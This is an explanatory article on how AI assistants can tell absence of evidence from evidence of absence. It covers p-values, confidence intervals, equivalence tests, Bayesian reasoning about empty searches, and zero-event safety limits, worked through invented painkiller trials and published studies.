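# Teaching AI assistants to distinguish absence of evidence from evidence of absence

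## What a null result can show

A null result means that a study or search did not find the effect or item it was meant to find. That effect or item may be absent, or it may exist but the study was too small or the search too shallow to find it. Statisticians, doctors and philosophers have long argued over how to tell these cases apart. The question now matters for AI assistants because people ask them to read trials, summarise research and search files. An assistant can wrongly report a weak study as proof that a treatment does nothing, or call an absence uncertain when good evidence supports it.

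Human researchers make the first mistake too. Sung, Yung and colleagues (1993), in *Octreotide infusion or emergency sclerotherapy for variceal haemorrhage*, randomly assigned patients bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet to either sclerotherapy, an injection that closes the veins, or a 48-hour infusion of the drug octreotide. The team recruited 100 patients, although its published report included a calculation that 1,800 were needed, and concluded that the two treatments were equally effective.

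The medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) discussed the trial in a one-page note, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. They pointed out that, with 100 patients, it had only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result even if the difference that the team regarded as clinically worthwhile existed. The data were compatible with one treatment curing up to 20 more patients in every hundred than the other, a difference that a trial of that size could easily have missed.

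The note's other main example is about fibrinolytic drugs, which dissolve blood clots. By the mid-1980s researchers had run 24 randomised trials of these drugs, mostly of streptokinase, in patients who had just had a heart attack. Only five showed a statistically significant effect, so anyone who simply counted trials would have counted nineteen against the drugs and five in favour. But the trials were small, none with more than 747 patients, and when pooled they showed 22% lower mortality. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant results of the individual trials for a long delay before doctors appreciated the value of streptokinase.

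Altman and Bland also cite a survey of 71 trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, all with non-significant results. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Doctors commonly called such trials "negative". Altman and Bland wanted the word dropped because it implies that a trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show one.

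### The statistical terms

The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect and the statistical model's assumptions held. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. Because the calculation assumes there is no effect, it cannot give the probability that there is none, so a p-value of 0.40 does not mean there is a 40% chance of no effect.

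*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misreadings of these quantities, several of which concern null results. A p-value of 0.70 means only that the data would not be unusual if there were no effect. Many readers take it as evidence for no effect, but the data would not be unusual under many other effect sizes either. Whenever the p-value is below 1, some effect other than zero fits the data better than zero does. Studies that are non-significant individually can also be significant when combined, as happened with streptokinase. If five studies each give p = 0.10, a standard method of combining them gives an overall p-value of 0.01.

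A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated studies, a stated share of such ranges, usually 95%, contains the true value. For null results, it is more useful to think of a 95% interval as the set of all effect sizes that give a p-value above 0.05 when the data are tested against them. A single p-value tests only one effect size, normally zero. Readers seem to draw better conclusions from intervals. According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, people who see results as intervals are less likely to make definitive statements that an effect is present or absent, and more likely to discuss how large it could be. Many of them still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

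Researchers can draw a conclusion from an interval only by comparing it with the smallest effect that matters, the size below which an effect would make no practical difference. They have to set this threshold before looking at the data, because anyone who sets it afterwards can place it just beyond the end of the interval and announce that the study excludes it. The choice depends on practical considerations, such as what patients notice or what a treatment costs, and can't be derived from statistics.

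Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. A trial may have excellent power to detect a large benefit and almost none to detect a modest one. A study's design fixes its power before any data come in, which limits its use in interpreting the results.

### Ruled out or inconclusive

A null result calls for one of two verdicts, "ruled out" or "inconclusive". "Ruled out" means the evidence excludes an effect large enough to matter, or the presence of the item sought. "Inconclusive" means the evidence is compatible both with an effect that matters and with none. For a single study with a sound design, the basic check is whether the confidence interval reaches the smallest effect that matters. Equivalence tests make this check formal by testing whether effects that large can be rejected.

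Three invented trials show that the p-value alone does not determine the verdict. Each compares a painkiller with a placebo on a 100-point pain scale, and the smallest effect that matters is 5 points in either direction. A positive difference means the painkiller gave more relief. The standard error measures how much the estimated difference would vary across repetitions of the trial.

| Trial | Difference | Standard error | p-value | 95% confidence interval | Power to detect 5 points | Verdict |
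|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | -6.8 to 8.8 | 24% | Inconclusive |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | -1.0 to 3.0 | over 99% | Ruled out |
| C | 6 | 4 | 0.13 | -1.8 to 13.8 | 24% | Inconclusive |

None of the three trials found a statistically significant effect, so an assistant that checks only for significance will treat them alike. But only Trial B rules out an effect large enough to matter. Trials A and B both estimate a difference of 1 point, and Trial A has a much higher p-value, so a reader who took a high p-value as a sign of absence would wrongly think Trial A was the stronger evidence of no effect. Trial A's confidence interval includes both a useful reduction in pain and a noticeable increase.

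"No effect" is most misleading as a description of Trial C. The trial's best estimate, 6 points, is larger than the smallest effect that matters. The trial was too imprecise to exclude zero, but on its own it is still better evidence that the painkiller works than that it doesn't.

Greenland and colleagues warn against concluding that there is no effect just because a high-powered trial found no significant difference. Suppose researchers plan a trial on the same pain scale with 90% power to detect a difference of 5 points, which takes a standard error of about 1.54, and then observe a difference of 2.9. The p-value is 0.06 against a true difference of zero, so the result is not significant, and 0.17 against a true difference of 5 points. Although the trial had high power and its result was not significant, the data fit a 5-point effect better than no effect, as the interval from about -0.1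 to 5.9 shows.

A false absence claim is the error of saying that something is absent when the evidence is inconclusive. The octreotide trial's conclusion was one, and "the painkiller does not work" would be one for Trial A or Trial C. A missed absence is the opposite error, calling the evidence inconclusive when it rules the thing out. Someone who read Trial B and called for more research into whether the drug gives worthwhile relief would be making this error. It looks modest and has drawn less criticism, but it wastes useful findings. *Negative and neutral results matter in abdominal wall surgery* describes one kind, a non-significant estimate whose interval is narrow enough to exclude any benefit that would justify a more costly or complex operation. A hospital that is told such a result is inconclusive may keep paying for the operation.

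Reducing one of the two errors can also increase the other. An assistant that answered "inconclusive" to every null result would never make a false absence claim, but it would get Trial B wrong every time.

A study can rule out an effect of a stated size only if the study is sound, and even then it doesn't show that the effect is exactly zero. Greenland and colleagues count it as a misreading to say that the data have refuted every effect size outside a 95% interval, because the interval depends on the 95% convention and on everything the analysis assumes, including that patients dropped out at random and that nobody chose which analysis to publish by looking at the results. If the sicker patients had dropped out of one arm of Trial B, its interval would be just as narrow but could be in the wrong place.

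False absence claims and missed absences occur even when no user is pressing for an answer, so neither is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to tell users what they seem to want to hear. For example, a user with no preferred answer pastes in the results of Trial A, asks what the trial found, and is told that the drug had no effect on pain. A sycophantic answer would depend on the user's visible preference and change with it. Pressure can make these errors worse, as when a worried parent asks an assistant to confirm that a medicine has no side effects. But training an assistant to resist pressure from users would not correct its misreading of Trial A, and would only make it defend that misreading more firmly.

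### When finding nothing counts against a claim

So far we have considered what an interval excludes. Searches for items, such as a document or a reported side effect, often produce no interval, so the reasoning has to start with Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability given new evidence.

Write H for the claim that the item exists and N for the event that a search finds nothing. The probability that both hold can be split in two ways:

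P(H | N) × P(N) = P(N | H) × P(H)

Here P(H | N) is the probability of H given N. Dividing by P(N) gives Bayes' rule:

P(H | N) = P(N | H) × P(H) / P(N)

The same equation holds for the claim that the item does not exist. Divide the first version by the second, and P(N) drops out:

P(H | N) / P(not-H | N) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(N | H) / P(N | not-H)]

The odds that an item exists after an empty search equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, is the probability of an empty search if the item exists divided by the probability of an empty search if it doesn't. The same measure can be applied to whole studies. If the search never reports an item that isn't there, the denominator is 1, so the ratio is simply the chance of missing an item that is there. Therefore, the more likely a search would be to find something if a claim were true, the more strongly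 finding nothing counts against the claim.

Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that a folder does or does not hold a certain signed contract. A thorough search would find the contract 90% of the time if it were there. The search finds nothing, either because the contract is there and the search missed it (probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05) or because the contract is not there (probability 0.5). The chance that the folder holds the contract is now 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. If a quick search that would find the contract only 10% of the time had found nothing, the chance would be 0.45 / 0.95, or 47%. Both searches would be reported as "nothing found", but the thorough one lowers the probability by about 41 points and the quick one by less than three.

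Evidence from weak searches can accumulate. About 22 quick searches, all empty, would bring the probability down to the same 9%, provided that each had an independent chance of finding the contract. Running one poor query 22 times over the same half of the folder does not meet that condition.

The starting probability also matters. If a clerk clearly remembers filing the contract, so that the person looking starts at 99%, the same thorough search, finding nothing, lowers the probability to 91%. The search provides as much evidence as before, but it is still reasonable to believe that the contract is there.

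Imperfect searches also raise false alarms, which bring the bottom of the ratio below 1. An empty result is evidence of absence only if the search reports the item more often when it is there than when it is not. By Altman and Bland's figures, the octreotide trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the worthwhile difference existed. A test at the conventional threshold has the same chance of one when there is no difference. A nonsignificant result was therefore about 95% probable either way, so knowing only that the result was not significant gave doctors no evidence about which was true.

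The same calculation distinguishes Trial A from Trial B. If a true effect of 5 points and no effect are equally likely at the start, and we learn only that the trial was not significant, the probability of the 5-point effect falls from 50% to 44% for Trial A and to about 0.1% for Trial B. Trial C has the same standard error as Trial A, so it would also give 44%, even though its estimate is much closer to 5 than to zero. This is a good reason to look at the numbers and not only at whether the result was significant.

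### Arguments from ignorance

The saying "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is older than the note that took it as a title, and is used more broadly. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) notes that the astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets, and that Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used it when United Nations inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The saying is too strong as a general rule. If finding something would have made a claim more probable, then looking and not finding it must make the claim less probable, even if only slightly. This is because the probability before the search is an average of the probabilities that would follow from each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is, so if one of them is above the average, another must be below it.

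Stephens gives three conditions under which absence of evidence is evidence of absence. The person must not already be certain of the claim, the evidence sought must be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, and the person must take everything relevant into account. In his example, finding no bear tracks in the snow outside a cabin is evidence that no bear has come by, unless a friend staying there likes to cover up bear tracks. Having seen no tracks is also not evidence if nobody went out to look. Similarly, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is right about a side effect that no one tested for, because not having found it is not even slight evidence of safety.

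The maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is nearly right in many other cases. In a post on misreading null results, Ben Kuhn observes that a sign over his door reading "Ben lives here" would be strong evidence of his name, but the lack of one is almost no evidence against it, since hardly anyone puts up such signs. A null result from an underpowered trial is similarly weak evidence against an effect. Altman and Bland were writing about such trials, and their warning is consistent with Bayes' rule. It is a mistake to apply that warning to Trial B, or to a search that would almost certainly have succeeded if there were something to find.

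Philosophers call this pattern the argument from ignorance, and textbooks since John Locke have listed it as a fallacy. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they do not with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The second can be a good argument if people ran proper tests, so the flaw in the first cannot be its form. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) had already concluded that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones. On this view, the ghost argument is weak because nobody has a test that would detect ghosts and because ghosts were improbable to begin with. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) extended the approach to other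 supposed fallacies, such as begging the question.

The same account explains why a positive finding is often more persuasive than a negative one. Suppose a toxicity test flags 70% of toxic drugs and clears 95% of safe ones, and half the drugs tested are toxic. A flagged drug is then 93% likely to be toxic, while a cleared drug is 76% likely to be safe. Both results are informative, but a clean result is weaker evidence because the test misses 30% of toxic drugs and wrongly flags only 5% of safe ones.

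Ordinary people seem to reason roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues had 73 students and staff at Cardiff University rate how convincing arguments in short dialogues were on a scale from 0 to 10. Positive arguments were rated slightly more convincing than negative ones, 4.53 against 4.27. The reliability of the source made about nine times as much difference, with arguments from a good source rated 5.58 and those from a poor one 3.21.

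A further experiment, with 72 students, varied how complete a record was, a property that Hahn and colleagues call epistemic closure and treat as a matter of degree. Railway timetables list every stop, so if a timetable does not list a stop, the train does not stop there. Newspaper archives, however, may not mention every secret treaty. In Hahn and colleagues' example of a staff picnic, "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming" means little when no one has replied to the invitation, and a good deal when everyone has. The students' ratings varied with the type of record, in their pattern as well as their level. In the library example, students were more convinced that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not say otherwise (6.16) than that it was missing because the catalogue did not say it was there (4.0). That result fits Hahn and colleagues' account, since the first argument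 has the same form as the one about ghosts. The experiment did not measure how complete the students believed each record to be, however, so it supports the explanation but does not confirm it.

*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) reports two further experiments, on gaps in data. People decided whether an absence was a coincidence or part of a pattern, and their judgments were consistent with a simple Bayesian model. These results suggest that the mistake in the octreotide paper came more from not asking what a trial of 100 patients could have detected than from a general inability to reason from absence, though they don't show that people interpret clinical trials reliably.

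Researchers who study the deep past appeal to missing evidence even though most organisms left no fossil and most events left no trace. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer argues that the probabilistic account cannot make sense of this practice, because it counts absence as evidence only where finding evidence is highly expected. Brewer thinks the researchers are justified because appealing to missing evidence gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. This plausibly describes how such research moves forward, but it is less damaging to the probabilistic account than it sounds, because Bayes' rule sets no threshold of expectation. A search with a 10% chance of success still yields a little evidence when it fails, and whether that evidence is worth pursuing is a separate question from how much there is.

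A harder problem is that the searcher may not know how likely the search was to succeed, and the calculation depends on this. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that people estimate it from what they know about their own minds and senses. A shopper who smells no durian, a fruit with a strong odour, concludes that the shop has none. Then the shopper wonders about a blocked nose, sniffs a mandarin, smells it, and becomes more confident that there are no durians, having learned only that their nose works. In laboratory tests with faint images, people are slower to judge that nothing was there than that something was, and less confident even when they are right. Mazor attributes this to their limited knowledge of what they would have seen.

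An assistant that reports "no such document" needs to check that its search could have found the document. One way is to run the same search for a document that is certainly in the folder. If that also comes back empty, the search is faulty or didn't cover enough of the folder, and the first empty result is very little evidence that the document is absent.

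## Test whether a study rules out an effect that matters

If a study reports an estimate and enough information to work out its standard error, an assistant can check a null result with an equivalence test instead of judging it by eye. The test assumes that the effect is large enough to matter and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. The usual version is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. The arithmetic takes a few minutes by hand, so anyone checking the assistant's answer can repeat it.

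### The procedure

The test requires choosing the smallest effect that matters, written Δ, before looking at the results. On the pain scale in the three invented trials, Δ is 5 points. Statisticians call -Δ and Δ the margins.

The next step is to find the estimated difference d and its standard error SE. Papers often leave out the standard error, but dividing the width of a 95% confidence interval by 3.92 gives a good approximation. If a paper gives only the estimate and a p-value, you can convert the p-value to a z-value, which is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. Dividing the estimate by the z-value gives the standard error. Trial B's p-value of 0.32 corresponds to a z-value of about 1, so its estimate of 1 point implies a standard error of about 1 point.

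An effect that matters could lie in either direction, so TOST has two null hypotheses. With θ for the true difference, they are:

H0L: θ ≤ -Δ

H0U: θ ≥ Δ

Each has its own test statistic:

zL = (d + Δ) / SE

zU = (d - Δ) / SE

These are ordinary significance tests against -Δ and Δ instead of against zero. At the 5% level, the first test rejects H0L if zL is at least 1.645, and the second rejects H0U if zU is at most -1.645. If both tests reject, the study rules out effects of Δ or more in either direction. Small samples need the t distribution instead of the normal one, which raises the cut-off to about 1.70 for two groups of 15. An assistant that can run code should leave the calculation to software. *An Introduction to t_TOST* (Caldwell, 2025) describes a function for the statistical language R that works much like R's standard t-test.

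A confidence interval gives the same test. Rearranging the two rejection rules gives d - 1.645 × SE ≥ -Δ and d + 1.645 × SE ≤ Δ. The left-hand sides are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, because 5% of a normal distribution lies beyond 1.645 standard errors on each side. So a study passes TOST at the 5% level when its 90% interval lies inside the margins.

Both tests can use a 5% threshold, even though running multiple tests usually calls for a stricter one. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that the true difference cannot be both below -5 and above 5, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true and can be wrongly rejected. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, add that the real error rate is slightly below 5%.

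Most papers print 95% intervals. If the 95% interval fits inside the margins, the 90% interval does too, and the study has passed a stricter test, at the 2.5% level rather than 5%. If the 95% interval extends slightly past a margin, the assistant needs to calculate the 90% interval, which is about 84% as wide. For example, with an estimate of 1 and a standard error of 2.2, the 95% interval runs from -3.3 to 5.3 and the 90% interval from -2.6 to 4.6. If only the 90% interval fits, the verdict depends on the level, so the assistant should state the level and should not choose it after seeing which interval fits.

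For the three painkiller trials, the results are:

| Trial | zL | zU | Larger one-sided p-value | 90% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 | -1.00 | 0.16 | -5.6 to 7.6 | Inconclusive |
| B | 6.00 | -4.00 | 0.00003 | -0.6 to 2.6 | Ruled out |
| C | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 | -0.6 to 12.6 | Inconclusive |

Researchers usually report only the larger of the two p-values, because if it is below 0.05, the other is too. Only Trial B passes. Trial C's p-value is above 0.5 because its estimate lies beyond the upper margin.

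Trial C does reject H0L, with a p-value of 0.003, so it rules out the possibility that the painkiller makes pain worse by 5 points or more. Many users care about only one direction, so they need only one of the two tests. A non-inferiority test, for example, checks that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set amount. Another trial might have an estimate of -3 and a standard error of 2, giving a 90% interval from -6.3 to 0.3. If a user asks whether the painkiller gives worthwhile relief, the assistant should say that the trial rules it out. If the user asks whether the painkiller is equivalent to placebo, the assistant should say that the trial is inconclusive, because it has not excluded noticeable harm.

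In *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, Tanboga (2026) calls a trial "negative" if it excludes a worthwhile benefit but not harm, and "neutral" if it excludes both. These labels are easy to misapply. One of Tanboga's "negative" examples has a hazard ratio (the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it) of 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.07. Tanboga elsewhere suggests 1.25 as a threshold for harm, and by that standard this trial also excludes harm and should be called neutral. An assistant is safer naming the effects a trial excludes than relying on a one-word label.

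### Significant but too small to matter

A study can pass both a significance test and an equivalence test, because the two test different hypotheses. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example in which researchers tire some participants by having them carry heavy boxes, and want to show that this did not also change their mood. Average positive mood is 4.55 in the tired group and 4.87 in the control group, and the researchers consider differences of less than half a point too small to matter.

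With 15 people in each group, the 90% interval for the difference runs from -0.99 to 0.35. It contains both zero and -0.5, so the study is inconclusive. If there were 200 people in each group, with the same means and spread, the difference of -0.32 would be statistically significant (p = 0.003). The larger TOST p-value would be 0.048, so the study would also narrowly rule out a difference of half a point or more. It would show that tiredness lowered mood, but by less than the researchers cared about. An assistant that reported only the significance test would make this result sound like a problem for the experiment.

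A study can also find a significant effect but fail the equivalence test, in which case the effect may or may not be large enough to matter. Showing that it is large enough takes a further test, which requires the whole interval to lie beyond the margin. *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) combines this test with TOST, so that one procedure tests whether an effect is below, within or above the range of effects too small to matter.

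### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

Hodges and Lehmann suggested in 1954 that researchers test whether two averages differ by more than the smallest difference of practical interest. The method developed mainly in drug research, where a manufacturer may need to show that a new formulation delivers as much of a drug into the blood as the old one. Westlake worked on the problem in the 1970s, and Schuirmann set out the two one-sided tests in the 1980s. Psychologists adopted the tests much later, when failed replications meant they needed a way to interpret null results. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) supplied a spreadsheet and an R package, and wrote that earlier attempts to introduce the tests to psychology had failed partly because psychologists lacked accessible software and guidance on setting margins.

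Regulators often set the margin for drug researchers. They conventionally accept a new formulation if the amount of drug reaching the blood is between 80% and 125% of the amount from the old one. In most other fields, researchers have to justify a margin themselves, and *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes several ways to do so.

One way to set the margin, meaning the smallest effect that matters, is to ask people what they notice. Anvari and Lakens had participants fill in a mood questionnaire twice, several days apart, and say whether their mood had changed. Among those who said it had changed "a little", scores had shifted on average by 0.26 points for positive mood and 0.28 for negative mood on a five-point scale, which suggests a margin of about 0.3. A theory can also imply a margin. If women's faces redden at the fertile stage of the menstrual cycle as a signal to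 men, men must be able to see the change. Burriss and colleagues found that women's faces did redden, but too little for men to see, so the change was too small to support the theory.

Costs can also determine the smallest effect that matters. In an analysis of mental training for drivers aged 75 and over, the estimated cost was $247.50 for the training and $22,000 for an accident. Training everyone was still worthwhile if it cut the risk of a collision by 25%, but a smaller reduction might not pay for the training. That margin would be wrong for a cheaper programme, so an assistant should state both the margin and its basis.

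Replications pose a special problem because the original researchers seldom said what result would count against their finding. Simonsohn's "small telescopes" approach sets the margin at the effect size that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, which is about 0.40 standard deviations for a study with 30 people in each group. If a replication rules out effects that large, the original study was too small to reliably detect any effect that is still possible. This is a reasonable way to challenge the original finding, but the margin depends only on the original sample size, so ruling out effects above it does not show that any remaining effect is unimportant.

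Lakens suggests that psychologists with no other basis for choosing a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to study. With 100 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of ruling out effects of about 0.41 standard deviations or larger if there is no effect. Lakens acknowledges that such a margin cannot show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone. An assistant should describe it as a limit on what the researchers could study.

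Margins in the original units are generally better than margins in standard deviations. A noisy questionnaire has a larger standard deviation, so a margin of 0.4 standard deviations covers more points on the scale. Two studies with the same difference and the same interval in points can therefore lead to different conclusions.

### When the margin is unreliable or missing

An analyst who sets the margin after seeing the data can make any study pass. Trial A would pass with a margin of 7.7 points. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) reports simulations in which the rate of false claims of equivalence rose as the margin depended more closely on the data.

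Campbell and Gustafson conclude that a margin has to be independent of the data, and that setting it in advance is only one way to ensure this. For example, a trial of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, failed to show that it was better than another treatment, and the manufacturer had set no non-inferiority margin. A statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration applied the agency's standard margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The upper end of the 95% interval was 0.3, so the agency accepted that Afrezza was non-inferior. Applying the margin late was acceptable because it came from outside the trial.

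Researchers comparing three and five days of steroid tablets for children with asthma also found no significant difference and had not set a margin in advance. They then chose 0.20 as the smallest important difference in symptom score and concluded that the two courses were equally efficacious. That choice may have been sensible, but a reader cannot tell whether they would have made the same choice if the confidence interval had ended at 0.25.

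A margin fixed in advance can still be too wide. Two trials tested whether the anticoagulant ximelagatran prevented strokes and other clots about as well as warfarin, allowing an absolute difference of 2 percentage points in the event rate. Both met that target. The Food and Drug Administration's advisers judged the margin too generous, and the agency, also worried about liver damage, refused approval. An assistant summarising those trials should report the 2-point margin next to the claim of non-inferiority, so the user can see how much worse the new drug could be.

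Users often paste in a result without mentioning a margin. The assistant should first look for one in the study's protocol or methods section, and then for an accepted standard in the field. A sample-size calculation may also include a difference, but this can be the effect the researchers hoped for rather than the smallest one worth having. If the assistant finds no suitable margin, it should report which effects the interval excludes rather than invent a margin to settle the question. For Trial A, the 90% interval excludes improvements of more than 7.6 points and deteriorations of more than 5.6. The assistant can then say that the trial is inconclusive for someone who cares about a 5-point difference, but rules out an effect large enough to matter to someone who cares only about 10 points or more.

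*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) follows this practice. For each null result, it reports the smallest margin at which the study would have passed TOST. It calls these figures "exclusion bounds" and does not claim equivalence, because the margins came from the data. One replication had an estimate of -0.082 standard deviations and a bound of 0.427. The paper describes this result as inconclusive because nobody could defend 0.427 as the smallest effect of interest.

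Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, would go further and replace the fixed margin with such a bound. They argue that researchers can rarely justify a margin objectively, while a bound serves decision makers with different needs. For instance, a hospital whose losses grow with the size of an effect can calculate its loss at the bound. Over repeated studies, its true loss will be no greater than the calculated loss at least 95% of the time. Critics reply that the study passes at its own bound by construction. Ng points out that an identical second study would pass at the same bound only about half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that the bound's value to decision makers does not depend on passing such a test.

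Their argument is stronger when no margin can be defended, as is usually the case for an assistant. But the bound doesn't show whether an effect of that size matters, so the user still has to decide. The bound is also guaranteed to hold at the stated confidence level only if the analyst fixes that level beforehand. An analyst who calculates bounds at several levels and reports the most pleasing one loses this guarantee, unless they use the more elaborate method that Koobs and Koning develop for this.

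### Planned power and observed power

Planned power helps researchers to design a study that can give a clear answer. For comparing two groups, Lakens gives an approximate formula for the number of people needed in each, assuming that the true effect is zero:

n = 2 × (zα + zβ/2)² / Δ²

Here Δ is in standard deviations, α is the significance level and β is the accepted chance of failing to rule the effect out. For a 5% level and 90% power, both z-values are 1.645, so a margin of half a standard deviation needs about 87 people per group (88 by the exact calculation). Halving the margin quadruples the number needed. If the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations instead of zero, the half-standard-deviation margin needs 109 people per group instead of 88, because the estimate tends to fall closer to the margin.

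Some studies are too imprecise to pass this test, whatever their estimate. Trials A and C each have a standard error of 4, so their 90% intervals are about 13 points wide and can't fit between margins that are 10 points apart. Anyone with a rough idea of how much pain scores vary could have worked this out before the trials began.

Once the results are in, the interval, rather than planned power, shows which effects they rule out. Many researchers still calculate "observed power", the power the study would have if the true effect equalled the estimate. Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 applied journals recommending power calculations after the fact, and some statistical packages print observed power automatically. The idea is that a non-significant result supports "no effect" if observed power was high, and means little if it was low.

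Hoenig and Heisey showed that observed power cannot establish whether a study rules out an effect that matters, because the p-value determines it completely. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, observed power is 1 - Φ(1.645 - z), where z is the observed z-value and Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a value. The p-value is 1 - Φ(z), so each can be calculated from the other. In this test, a p-value of 0.05 means an observed power of 50%, and any non-significant result means less.

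Observed power would also mislead an assistant about the three painkiller trials. With the usual two-sided test, observed power is 6% for Trial A, 17% for Trial B and 32% for Trial C. An assistant that relied on these figures would call Trial B badly underpowered and its result inconclusive, which is a missed absence. It would also rank Trial C as the best evidence of no effect, although Trial C has the largest estimate and the smallest p-value. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

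A related habit is to treat the effect that a study had, say, 80% power to detect as the largest effect still possible. That figure can be too low or too high. In one of Hoenig and Heisey's examples, a study has about 97% power to detect an effect of 4, but its estimate is 2 and its 95% interval reaches 4.01, so it has not excluded 4. For the replication in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, the effect detectable with 80% power was 0.588 standard deviations, but the data excluded anything beyond 0.427.

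Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) accepts the criticism for a single non-significant result but objects to applying it to every power calculation made after a study. Across many studies, estimated power can show that a literature contains more significant results than it should. The post adds that planning a new study from an old estimate is just as unreliable. In one example, the interval around the estimate is compatible with power anywhere from 6% to 99%. Researchers can avoid this by planning for the smallest effect that matters, which does not depend on a noisy estimate.

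### When no events occurred

Safety questions often concern events that nobody in a study experienced. If none of 300 patients had a serious reaction, the estimated rate is zero, and so is the standard error from the usual formula, which would wrongly imply certainty. A simple method gives an upper limit on the true rate.

Suppose that each patient independently has a probability p of the reaction. The chance that none of n patients has it is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

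(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is about -3. When p is small, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications to use the rule for more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives 10%, and the exact figure is 9.5%.

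For 300 patients, the upper limit is 1%. Whether that is reassuring depends on the smallest rate that matters. If users would worry about a reaction in one patient in a thousand, the study is inconclusive. Ruling out that rate would take about 3,000 patients without a reaction. "No serious reactions occurred" would be true of both studies, but only the larger one would justify saying that the risk is below one in a thousand.

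The 3 in 3/n comes from putting all 5% in one tail. A note from the University of York uses 2.5% to match the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n. The calculation assumes that the researchers would have recorded every reaction. If they would have caught only half, the one-sided limit doubles to about 6/n.

An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a cautious limit in a later decision can backfire. A health service that took 1% as the expected rate would plan for 1,000 reactions among 100,000 patients. If similar drugs cause the reaction in about one patient in 10,000, a better guess would be nearer ten. Treating the limit as the likely rate could keep a useful drug from people who need it.

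### Should equivalence testing be routine?

*Beyond "non-significant" results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026) recommends using TOST to distinguish negligible effects from inconclusive evidence. It explains the method for paired and unpaired comparisons and comes with a free online calculator. Psychologists, medical researchers and drug regulators already use TOST, but much of the life and natural sciences does not, according to a statement from the University of Oxford, where Tomek works.

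A reader commenting on Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026) called this concern puritan. The reader argued that scientists can interpret clearly reported numbers for themselves and that policing phrases only produces stock wording. Tomek replied that people often read quickly and have little intuition for statistical power. He added that a claim of "no difference" is easy to check in the original paper, but later papers repeat it without the numbers. His reply is especially persuasive for AI assistants, because many of their users see only the summary.

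A more serious objection is that the verdict depends on a margin that researchers may be unable to defend. But saying that a treatment has no effect also assumes some view of which effects are negligible, since no study can show that an effect is exactly zero. Rainey (2026), in *Equivalence Tests Using {marginaleffects}*, recalls a speaker who had predicted no effect and took a non-significant result as confirmation. If the speaker had stated a margin, the audience could have seen whether the data ruled out effects large enough to matter. When no margin can be defended, an assistant can still report the bound on the effect.

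Small studies will usually be inconclusive, which may disappoint researchers. The Oxford statement defends an inconclusive result as the honest one. Across many studies, equivalence tests control how often researchers wrongly rule out an effect, but they do not give the probability that a particular effect is negligible. Lakens suggests reporting them alongside Bayesian methods, which address that question.

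Even with a well-chosen margin, a badly run study can appear to rule out an effect that matters. Suppose a painkiller reduces pain by 6 points, but half the patients assigned to it never take it. The average difference from placebo would be about 3 points. With a standard error of 1, the 90% interval would run from 1.4 to 4.6, and the trial would pass TOST with a margin of 5. The trial would correctly rule out a 5-point effect of prescribing the drug under those conditions, even though taking the drug reduces pain by 6 points. Before accepting a "ruled out" verdict, an assistant should check whether patients took the treatment and whether the measurements could have detected a change. Lakens notes that outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether researchers ran an experiment competently, and that anyone who doubts it can only repeat the study.

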